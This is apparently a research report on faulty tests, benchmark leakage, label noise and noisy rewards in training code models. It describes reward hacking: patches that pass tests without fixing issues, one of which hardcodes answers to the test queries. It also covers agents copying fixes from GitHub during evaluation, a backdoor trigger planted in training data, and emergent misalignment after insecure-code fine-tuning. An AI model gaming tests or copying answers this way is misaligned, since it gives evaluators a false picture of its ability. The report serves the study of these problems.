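When developers write tests to check their own change, another patch can pass them and still be wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the affected code from tests that run it but don't check the behaviour that matters. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from the mathematics library SymPy, where creating a point crashed under a certain setting. A generated patch passed the tests, but unlike the developers' fix, it no longer raised the proper exception for a point with a complex coordinate.

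*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested whether a model could write patches that pass a task's tests without solving the issue. For 49 tasks, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and the start of the real fix, and asked for such patches. The first version of the study reported finding them on 14 tasks, or 28.6%, which other papers still cite as 28.5%. Rajan then compared every passing patch with the real fix and found that on three of those tasks, the only patch that passed was the real fix itself. The corrected figure is 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

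Even the corrected figure depends heavily on the method. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks on average, though some of its patches may be valid alternatives to the developers' fix. Counting only patches that behave differently from that fix on an input the issue describes gives rates of 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger. Each of these percentages is the share of tasks on which at least one wrong patch passes, so none of them is an FP, which is the share of wrong patches that pass.

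Some patches that pass in ordinary benchmark runs are also wrong, but estimates of how many vary widely, and no figure is settled. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, or about 20%. Before that evaluation, the *SWE-ABS* team revised or removed new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details of the reference patch. On DeepSWE, another benchmark, Rajan confirmed 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches as wrong, while an audit tool called TestJack refuted 43.5% of passing runs. The two audits covered different runs, and Rajan counted a patch only if three model reviews agreed it was wrong.

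### The audits and withdrawals of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task on the Python checker Pylint required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the description, as in a SymPy task that described one problem but had tests covering three.

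OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, but retracted that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An agent-assisted review judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 34.1% broken. The faults included tests that were too lax as well as tests that were too strict.

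In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired 391 of those tasks and discarded 89. To check a rewritten description, they had a second engineer solve the task from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the reference patch. One task asked for a scanner of installed Mac applications. If the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the hidden test expected `Sample`, but the description led models to return `Sample.app`. Once the new description stated the rule, all five systems they compared solved the task, which no earlier setup had done. Every earlier setup had failed 18 of 27 such repaired tasks. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18, so the earlier failures on those 15 were due to the benchmark rather than the models. The best system now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

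Scores on the repaired benchmark may now be too high. Dan and colleagues kept the hidden tests almost unchanged and discarded tasks whose tests they judged inadequate. When Rajan looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests in 100 of the repaired tasks, the tests in 23 still accepted one. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries, but it only looked up answers in a table of the 16 queries used in the tests. Training environments also have faulty tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that the tests reject a valid fix in 1,091 of 2,265 training tasks.

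A simple model from *UniCode* (2025) helps to interpret scores on a partly broken benchmark. If a share α of the tasks is broken, and a model solves a share p of the sound tasks and passes a share q of the broken ones, its score is (1 − α)p + αq. In SWE-bench Verified, at least 82 of the 500 tasks are broken (59.4% of a subset of 138), so α is at least 0.164. If those 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Yet *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, which means it passed at least 57 of them. Some of these passes may have come from correct guesses about missing requirements, but the requirements may also have been in the model's training data.

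### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the training data contain test tasks or near copies of them. Suppose a model solves 40% of new tasks but can recall answers to 90% of those it has seen. If 30% of the test tasks have leaked, it scores 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40%, or 55%, which is 15 points higher than it would score without memorisation. If a dataset contains duplicates, a random split can cause leakage by putting one copy in the training set and another in the test set. Removing exact duplicates still leaves near copies, such as those with renamed variables.

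OpenAI found direct signs of leakage in models from three companies. GPT-5.2 reproduced one reference fix exactly when given a short piece of the issue, and Gemini 3 Flash did the same for another task when given little more than the task's identifier. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that was not requested in the issue. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

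Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much models benefit from familiar code. They reworded each issue, renamed files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), and reordered and rewrote some of the code without changing what the program did. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. The other three models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points, though the 14.4-point loss was on 300 tasks selected for strong evidence of leakage. Where the team tested each change separately, renaming caused most of the decline.

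Disguised code might simply be harder to work with, since good names help any reader. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.27% with or without the disguise. This suggests that the earlier losses came from familiarity with the original code, but a test of one model that solved 19 tasks could have missed a modest effect. Knowing Django well makes a model more useful to people who work on Django, but its score then overstates how well it would do on a company's private code.

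Agents with internet access can also look up the answer during the evaluation. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

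### Remedies for leakage

One way to reduce leakage is to split the data by project, so that a model is not tested on a method after training on others from the same project. This does not catch code that programmers have copied between projects, and it is hard to apply to a pretrained model that may have been trained on most of public GitHub. Scale AI therefore chose SWE-Bench Pro's public projects for their strict copyleft licences, which might discourage companies from training on them, and added private code from start-ups. OpenAI still found signs of leakage in SWE-Bench Pro, but they were fewer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified.

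Splitting by date is easier to apply to pretrained models. LiveCodeBench records when each programming-contest problem appeared, so an evaluator can use only problems newer than the model. However, each new model makes some problems too old to use, and the recent ones may be few or cover few kinds of issue, as Chen, Yang and colleagues point out. A new issue can also concern a familiar old project, and a new contest problem can closely resemble an old one.

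Newly written problems avoid both difficulties if their writers keep them private and don't adapt known ones. OpenAI now favours this approach, despite its cost. But outsiders can't check private tests for the kinds of error that the audits found in public ones, and published problems soon stop being new. HumanEval's problems, for example, were also written by hand, but they have been public since 2021.

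A benchmark without leakage can still be unrepresentative. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that experienced engineers could complete about 90% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in under an hour. Even with perfect tests and no leakage, a high score on it would mostly measure how well a model makes small repairs to Python projects.

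## Wrong labels in supervised training

Errors in training data change the model itself, whereas errors in a benchmark only distort its score. The harm from training errors depends on what is wrong with the training pairs and, often more, on whether the same mistake recurs.

### What can be wrong with a training pair

A training example can be mislabelled even when its code is good, if it pairs an input with an output that belongs to a different input. For example, a script may attach a description to the next function in the file instead of the one it describes.

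```python
# Input: "Return the number of days in a month."
def month_name(month):
    return calendar.month_name[month]
```

A wrong program attempts the task in its description but does it incorrectly, like a leap-year function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four.

An underspecified input leaves out something that the output depends on.

```python
# Input: "Sort the customers."
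def sort_customers(customers):
    return sorted(customers, key=lambda c: c.last_order, reverse=True)
```

This description doesn't specify that the most recent order should come first. The function is a reasonable answer, but a model trained on it may give the wrong program to someone who wanted alphabetical order.

Code can also do what the description asks and still be insecure or outdated.

```python
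# Input: "Find a user by name."
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'").fetchone()

# Input: "Add a row to the table."
def add_row(table, row):
    return table.append(row, ignore_index=True)
```

The first function works for ordinary names, but an attacker who types database commands into the name field can change the query. The second worked until version 2.0 of the pandas library removed `append`, so the pair was correct when written but is now wrong. Security can change in the same way. In their review of data faults, He and colleagues cite an audit by Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), which identified 19,944 file versions in training data whose newer versions fix known vulnerabilities.

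Whether `find_user` counts as label noise depends on whether "find a user" means "find a user safely". Such choices greatly affect estimates of the noise rate η. An earlier rule-based analysis estimated that about 41% of TLC, a collection of Java methods with summaries, was noisy. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), six researchers scored 100 TLC pairs from 0 to 2. More than 80% scored above 1, and fewer than 5% scored 0.5 or less.

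Each kind of fault can be random or systematic:

| Fault | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong link | A processing error attaches descriptions to arbitrary functions | A linking rule picks `size` whenever a test calls it just before the assertion |
| Wrong program | Programmers make unrelated slips in different places | Many programmers use the short leap-year rule |
| Underspecified input | Each author picks a different sort order | Every author assumes American date order |
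| Insecure or outdated code | One script contains an unusual security hole | Thousands of functions copy the same unsafe query from a tutorial |

### What random noise costs

The classical result on random label noise, from *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), concerns a much simpler problem than writing programs. A learner must pick the correct rule from N candidates, each of which answers a yes-or-no question such as "is this a leap year?" The training labels start out correct, and noise then flips each one independently with probability η, which is below one half and the same for every input. The learner chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest of the resulting labels.

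Let e be the true error rate of a rule. The rule disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, which has probability (1 − η)e, or if the rule is right and the label wrong, which has probability η(1 − e). The total is

disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η)e.

This is the benchmark formula from the previous section, with both of the verifier's error rates equal to η, so J = 1 − 2η. Noise narrows the gaps between the rules' expected disagreement rates but doesn't change their order, so the correct rule still has the lowest rate. Without noise, a rule that errs on 10% of inputs disagrees with 10% of the labels, and the correct rule disagrees with none. At η = 0.4, the rates are 42% and 40%.

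The gap has shrunk to a fifth, but the learner needs 25 times as many examples to see it, because chance fluctuations in an average shrink only with the square root of the number of examples. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the exact statement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has a true error rate below ε if the number of examples m satisfies

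m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

The proof uses the fact that a rule with an error rate of ε or more has an expected disagreement rate at least ε(1 − 2η) above that of the correct rule. If every observed rate differs from its expected value by less than half that gap, no such rule can have the lowest observed rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average falls from its expected value, any one rule fails this condition with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2). Keeping this bound to at most δ/N limits the total across all N rules to δ, and solving for m gives the formula.

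The last column below applies it to 1,000 rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Noise rate η | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | 100,000 noisy examples are worth | Sufficient examples, 1,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 2,100 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 64,000 | 3,300 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 36,000 | 5,900 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 16,000 | 13,200 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 4,000 | 53,000 |

At η = 0.3, 70,000 of the 100,000 labels are correct, but the whole set is only as useful for training as 16,000 clean labels, because the wrong labels cancel out some of the correct ones.

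The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be more than the learner needs. If the labels were known to be perfect, the learner could drop a rule at its first mistake, and Angluin and Laird show that ln(N/δ)/ε examples would then be enough, about 100 here instead of 2,100. Much of that difference arises because the simple proof gives a loose bound. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. That bound has the same factor for noise, and it also covers infinite classes of rules by replacing ln N with a measure of their flexibility. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), some polynomial growth in the number of examples is unavoidable as η approaches one half, whatever method is used.

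The learner doesn't have to know η exactly, because an upper bound below one half can replace it in the formula. Angluin and Laird also show how to estimate the rate from the data. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is harder, and they prove that it is intractable in general. Code models are instead trained by adjusting millions or billions of parameters to make the given outputs more probable, so the factor is only a rough guide to how noise affects them.

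### Errors concentrated on a few inputs

The theorem also assumes that every input is equally likely to be mislabelled. Suppose the leap-year labels come from running the short rule, and 2% of the years in the data are ones like 1900, on which that rule is wrong. Then η is only 0.02, and by the formula, about 9% more examples should compensate. But every label for 1900 is wrong, and a million more examples labelled the same way would only add evidence for the wrong rule.

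The overall noise rate can be a poor guide to the harm from wrong labels, because the danger comes from errors that can concentrate on particular inputs. Diochnos explains that each input may have its own noise rate, and the right label remains the more common one as long as that rate stays below one half for every input. An adversary who can only decide whether to flip labels at randomly chosen places doesn't increase the number of examples needed.

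Kearns and Li proved that if an adversary can replace a share η of the examples with any inputs and labels it chooses, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 5%, the limit is 4.8%. Suppose two rules differ on a single input, which makes up 5% of the real cases. The adversary adds copies of that input with the opposite label until both labels are equally common. The data then look the same whichever rule is correct, so collecting more doesn't help. Random errors in 40% of the labels increase the amount of data needed, but adversarial errors in under 5% of the examples can make it impossible to guarantee an error rate below 5% with any amount of data. Most code corpora have no adversary, but a popular tutorial with a bug can concentrate errors in much the same way.

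### When the output is a program

All wrong labels for a yes-or-no question are the same, because it has only one wrong answer, but a function description can be paired with countless different wrong programs. For example, if 60% of the training pairs for one description contain the same correct program, the other 40% might contain forty different wrong programs, each in 1% of the pairs, or the same wrong program every time.

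A model that fits these data perfectly and samples from its own probabilities writes a wrong program 40% of the time in both cases. The error rates differ when the user makes the model favour its more probable outputs, usually by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. If we simplify by applying temperature to whole programs, a value of 0.5 squares each program's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. This reduces the share of wrong programs from 40% to about 1% when the errors are scattered, but only to 31% when a single error is repeated.

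The correct program can be the most common output in the training data even when most outputs are wrong, as long as the errors are scattered. If 10% of the pairs contain the right program and the other 90% are split evenly among ninety different wrong ones, the right program is still ten times as common as any other. The error rate can therefore exceed one half, which is the limit for binary labels.

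But correct programs vary too. A programmer can write the leap-year function as one long condition, as nested `if` statements or as a call to `calendar.isleap`. If the correct 60% is divided equally among six versions, each makes up 10% of the training pairs. A faulty version with 40% is then the most probable single program, even though most of the pairs are right. Always choosing the model's most probable output would give worse results than sampling from it.

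*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Liu and Jin, 2026) examines why random errors tend to cancel. Each training example produces a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters. At the start of training, the gradients of clean examples had an average similarity of 0.52, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, compared with 0.001 for corrupted examples. With half the examples corrupted, doubling the number of examples in each update from four to eight increased the combined push of the clean ones by 88%. The combined push of the corrupted ones grew by only 45%, close to the 41% expected from independent random pushes.

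Liu and Jin also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on web text in which half the tokens to be predicted were random, while keeping the amount of clean text constant. The loss on clean test text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which they describe as a modest increase. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, this rise of 0.72 means that the model gave the right tokens, on average, a little under half of their former probability. A perfect fit to the corrupted data would also roughly halve these probabilities, because half the training targets are random, and would therefore raise the loss by about ln 2, or 0.69.

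The model apparently learned the language nearly as well as before, but it also learned to assign half its probability to random tokens. That half is spread over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so choosing the most probable token would remove most of the damage. Plain sampling would still produce a random token about half the time, and the resulting program would almost never run.

### How models memorise wrong labels

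Random errors cancel out only while the model learns patterns that many examples share. A model with enough parameters can also memorise individual pairs of code and label. If a method that swaps two numbers is labelled `getWeight`, nothing about swapping predicts that name, but the model can still reproduce it by relying on something peculiar to the example, such as an odd combination of variable names.

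Rabin, Alipour and colleagues (2021), in *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models*, replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the labels in several code datasets with wrong ones. In one task, the model had to name a Java method from its body, and the wrong labels were the names of other methods. Code2Vec, with 63 to 368 million parameters depending on the dataset, fitted the wrong names almost as well as the right ones. Code2Seq, with at most about a tenth as many parameters, could not fit them, and its scores fell on both the training and test data.

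Memorisation is hard to detect with the usual measurements. Code2Vec's training curves looked nearly the same with real and nonsense labels, and its test scores fell only slightly. The gap between training and test scores, which developers often use to detect memorisation, followed no consistent pattern. Rabin and colleagues suggest adding noise deliberately, because a model that fits corrupted labels as easily as the originals has more capacity than the task needs. In most of the other models, even a little noise reduced confidence in the predictions, which makes it harder to separate reliable outputs from guesses.

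They also damaged the inputs, which gives some idea of what underspecification does. Deleting one random statement from each method hardly affected the naming models, presumably because the rest of the method still suggested the name. In another task, CodeBERT, an early pretrained model, wrote descriptions of Ruby functions. Masking the words in the code that also appeared in the description reduced its scores on undamaged functions. A missing detail matters if the output depends on it and nothing else in the input supplies it.

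### Does robustness in classification carry over to generation?

Pretrained models resist random label noise much better than models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues trained five models to recognise which of 250 programming problems a Java program solves. In one version of the training data, a wrong label could be any of the other problems, and in a second version it was always the next problem in the list. The table gives accuracy on clean test data.

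| Model | Pretrained | No noise | 50% random | 40% systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 93.04% | 56.57% | 56.32% |
| GIN | no | 93.23% | 78.73% | 61.42% |
| CodeBERT | yes | 98.05% | 96.05% | 85.58% |
| GraphCodeBERT | yes | 98.26% | 96.48% | 87.85% |
| UnixCoder | yes | 98.39% | 96.67% | 90.21% |

The pretrained models lost no more than two points when half the labels were random, but 8 to 12 points when a smaller share was wrong in a consistent way. The difference comes from how the wrong labels are distributed. The training set has 45,000 programs, or 180 per problem. With 50% random noise, about 90 of the 180 keep the right label and the rest are spread across 249 wrong labels, with an average of fewer than one program each. With 40% systematic noise, 108 have the right label and 72 share the same wrong one.

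With 50% random noise, the LSTM's accuracy on clean validation data peaked after about 15 passes through the training data and then fell as it began to memorise the wrong labels. CodeBERT reached its best accuracy within a few passes and stayed near it for many more, which Wang and colleagues attribute to what the model had learned in pretraining.

These results come from models of about 125 million parameters, which is very small today, and there are good reasons not to apply them directly to code generation. A classifier picks the most probable option from a short list, so a wrong label with a 10% chance never appears in its output. A program requires hundreds of choices, and one bad token can break it. A code corpus also rarely contains 180 solutions to the same description, so the model has to combine what it learns from different descriptions and is less protected against errors in the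 solutions to any one of them.

There is less direct evidence on generation. Rabin and colleagues gave at least 25% of the Ruby functions the description of a different function. CodeBERT fitted most of the corrupted sets nearly as well as the clean one, but its descriptions of new functions got worse as the noise increased. However, the model was generating English, where a few wrong words do less harm than in code.

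To study systematic errors, Liu and Jin replaced some of the training targets in translation and summarisation with the output of a partly trained model. Replacing half the targets raised the loss by 31.5% in translation and 17.9% in summarisation. They argue that the loss rose less in summarisation because the long articles gave the model more information to overcome bad targets. If so, bad targets might harm a code model less when its input is a repository of related code than when it is a one-line description. But translation and summarisation differ in many other ways, and neither involves code.

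Most recent experiments on code generation remove faults from a corpus instead of adding them. He and colleagues describe one by Fujii and colleagues (2025), who removed non-compiling code from the pretraining data and held the model's design, the number of training tokens and the rest of the data constant. The model then generated correct programs more often. This is good evidence that wrong programs in the training data harm generation, although it covers only errors that a compiler can detect.

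The evidence on descriptions is mixed. In *DataRecipe* (2024), Kim and colleagues improved every model they tested by applying several corrections to the data together. Correcting only the match between descriptions and code had varied effects that were not statistically significant overall. CleanTest's relevance filter, by contrast, coincided with more than half of the gain in test generation. An experiment would give clearer evidence if it corrupted a known share of descriptions, fine-tuned a current model on them and ran its programs against reliable tests, but none of the experiments described here does this.

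### Why consistent flaws act as lessons

Supervised training has no separate signal for quality, so the model learns a recurring flaw as it would any other pattern. Each unsafe query in the training data shifts the model in roughly the same direction, and more data from the same source reinforces that shift. If the flaw occurs with a recognisable kind of input, the model can learn when to produce it. He et al. describe an experiment on hardware designs in which researchers added malicious examples containing a trigger to the training data. The model then produced the malicious design when the trigger appeared.

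Flaws that nobody planted can spread in the same way. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which Cotroneo and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets with different shares of vulnerable functions. They found that models trained on a larger share produced vulnerable code more often. Those datasets had fewer than 700 functions. Improta and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect also appears at a realistic scale, with flaws at their natural frequency.

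They collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions from The Stack, a large public corpus, and checked them with Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known patterns of bad practice. They applied 686 of its rules, 582 of them about security. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions, and another 0.8% had syntax errors. The team fine-tuned one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on all the functions and another on the 4.16 million that remained after cleaning. They then had each copy write the same 551,641 functions.

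| | Training data, full | Output, full data | Output, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with quality flaws | 4.98% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 0.8% | 7.13% | 6.68% |

Cleaning the training data removed 63% of the quality flaws from the generated code, or about 20,000 flawed functions. The models trained on the original and cleaned data wrote correct code at similar rates. The smaller size of the cleaned set probably does not explain the drop in flaws, because cleaning removed under 6% of the pairs, and removing that many at random would have left the share of flawed examples unchanged.

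Removing faulty examples hardly changed how common syntax errors were, and the first column suggests why. Syntax errors were about eight times as common in the output as in the training data, so most of them must have had a cause other than faulty examples. Flaws were about equally common in both, as one would expect if the model mostly copied them. Semgrep's rules also describe recurring patterns by design, so the flaws it finds are the kind a model learns most easily.

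Of the functions generated by the model fine-tuned on cleaned data, 2.16% were still flawed, even though that data contained no functions that Semgrep had flagged. The model may have learned these flaws during pretraining, which Improta and colleagues did not change. They also used Semgrep both to choose which functions to remove and to check the model's output, so the experiment did not measure flaws that Semgrep's rules don't cover. The similar correctness scores show that security can improve with little change in functional correctness, so a team that tracked only the share of programs passing tests would have seen no reason to clean the data.

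Training on insecure code can even change how a model behaves outside coding. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered ordinary coding requests with insecure code without saying so. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The team then kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. A model trained on those pairs did not show the broader change. Since the outputs were the same in both sets, the difference came from whether the insecure code was what the user had asked for.

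## Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning from tests

A wrong program in a supervised corpus can teach the model a new mistake, whereas a faulty test in RLVR can only strengthen or weaken something the model already does at least occasionally. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reach seemingly opposite conclusions about how much harm this causes, but they study different kinds of error.

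### How GRPO turns test results into updates

Most experiments on wrong rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close variant. GRPO compares each program with other attempts at the same task. One update has four steps:

1. Sample. The model writes a group of programs for one task, typically between 4 and 16.
2. Score. The tests give each program a reward r, such as 1 for passing and 0 for failing.
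3. Normalise. Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation gives each program's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Update. Training raises the probability of the tokens in programs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability too far from its old value in one round.

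Suppose the model writes eight leap-year functions. Two are correct, two check only whether the year is divisible by four, and four fail even on ordinary years. Sound tests accept only the two correct functions, while weak tests also accept the two that check only divisibility by four.

| Program | Number in group | Advantage, sound tests | Advantage, weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +1.73 | +1 |
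| Short rule | 2 | −0.58 | +1 |
| Wrong on ordinary years | 4 | −0.58 | −1 |

Under the weak tests, the short rule gets the same advantage as the correct function. The correct function's advantage is also smaller than before, because more programs in the group now pass. If all eight programs had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

### Flipping the rewards of a whole group

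Some noise does surprisingly little to this procedure. Suppose that, with probability p, an error reverses every reward in a group, so that each r becomes 1 − r. The group's mean m becomes 1 − m, and each program's distance from the mean changes sign:

(1 − r) − (1 − m) = −(r − m).

The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage A becomes −A. Averaged over flipped and unflipped groups, the expected advantage is

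(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

When the share of flipped groups, p, is 20%, the average update is 60% as strong as it would be with no flips, but still in the right direction. At 50% the average update is zero, and above 50% it reverses. Random errors in yes-or-no labels have the same effect, with the error rate η in place of p.

Plesner and colleagues derive this result and list its conditions. It applies to a fixed model and group, and the noise must be able to flip every program's reward. In their experiments, an answer without a code block always received −0.25, so the model could learn to produce code blocks even at 50% noise. Clipping also breaks the simple scaling once token probabilities have moved far enough. The usual optimiser, Adam, rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so a gradient 60% as large does not necessarily make the model learn at 60% of the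 speed.

Errors that flip the rewards of individual programs independently are more disruptive than group flips. The expected reward is the same, p + (1 − 2p)r, but GRPO normalises each group after the errors have changed how its programs rank. If one program in a group of eight is correct and each reward flips with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one wrong program earns a reward is 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). With whole-group flips at the same rate, 90% of groups contain no errors.

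### Learning, drift and collapse

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed errors that affect each program independently. Their mean-field analysis replaces each group's random results with their average, as if the groups were very large.

Let b be the probability that the model writes a wrong program for a given task. The expected reward of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by J (Youden's index, 1 − FN − FP), and normalising divides this gap by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. The probability b then changes over training time t as

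db/dt = −s × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²,

where s is the step size. The factor b(1 − b) enters twice. GRPO needs both right and wrong programs to compare, and a probability close to 0 or 1 also moves less for the same push.

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, b falls towards 0 and the model learns.
- If J is 0, b has no systematic direction and can only drift.
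- If J is below 0, b rises towards 1 and performance collapses.

According to Rad and colleagues, noise changes only the speed of learning as long as J is positive. For example, a verifier with FP = FN = 0.25 has a J of 0.5, so a model that is right half the time learns half as fast as it would with a perfect verifier.

The most restrictive assumption behind this result is that all wrong programs for a task are equally likely to pass, which rules out a test that always accepts one particular mistake. The result also assumes that the model sometimes writes a correct program and that training takes small steps with fresh samples. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model (a KL penalty). With that penalty, b settles at an intermediate value that depends on J, so noise does lower the final accuracy. The equation describes only the tasks used in training, and only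 experiments can show how well the model generalises to new ones.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python tasks. They flipped the test results at chosen rates, ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, and measured accuracy on 594 other tasks. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of those 594 tasks.

| J | FP | FN | Solved after training |
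|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, and it appears on tasks the model had not seen. But none of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one in the time available, so the experiment does not show that they eventually would.

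The two runs with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues say this supports the rates they predict for late training, but those rates imply the opposite, because the error should eventually shrink like 1/t² without false negatives and only like 1/t with them. Their equation does predict the observed order early in training, and these runs were probably still in that phase. At the starting accuracy, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the run with only false negatives should learn a little over twice as fast.

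### Random flips on MBPP

Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group flips on MBPP, the set of short Python problems. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems, with 16 programs per group, and evaluated it on 90 others. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that a program passed. Without noise, training raised the average reward on the 90 problems from 48.7% to about 89%. The table gives the average of two late evaluations, over three to six runs per setting.

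| Groups flipped | Average reward | Difference from no noise, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | |
| 10% | 88.4% | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 88.4% | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 87.0% | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 80.6% | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 35.5% | −53.5 (runs varied widely) |

With up to 20% noise, the average loss stayed below one point, but the intervals include losses of up to 4.3 points. The intervals reflect only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so the result could differ on other problems. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer within the length limit and put the code in a block, a skill that the noise left largely intact.

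Noise on individual programs lowered scores more than noise on whole groups, as expected from the ranking argument. The best score without noise was 90.0%. With 10% noise, it was 89.1% when results were flipped for whole groups, 86.4% when each program's results were flipped separately, and 85.4% when each test result was flipped separately. The second model, GLM4 9B, also did worse under both kinds of individual noise. However, most of these settings had only one or two runs.

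Plesner and colleagues show that their experimental design cannot determine whether false positives or false negatives are worse. They drew one false-positive decision and one false-negative decision for each group of programs. A false-positive decision alone makes every program in the group pass, and a false-negative decision alone makes them all fail. In both cases all rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group, so swapping the two rates does not change what it learns about correctness.

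Nearly random errors occur in practice, for instance when the reward depends on speed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran unchanged code on machines that were also busy with training, and its speed ranking against human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. They had to run the programs on separate, isolated machines to get a usable signal.

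When a language model judges code, its errors are less random. Instead of running tests, Plesner and colleagues had a model read the code and predict whether each test would pass. The trained model peaked at 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 70.4% and then declined, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results. Each judge was used in only one run, so the comparison can't show which of their errors harmed training.

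### Reference answers that are always wrong

The noise in those MBPP experiments was drawn again each time the model attempted a problem. Zhu and Kang studied errors that persist, such as a wrong reference answer.

Zhu and Kang began with mathematics, where Rulin Shao and colleagues had found that models improved almost as much with an answer key containing only wrong answers as with a correct one. The supposedly wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them and found that 8 were correct. Some had been marked wrong because the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and others because the checking program didn't recognise an equivalent form.

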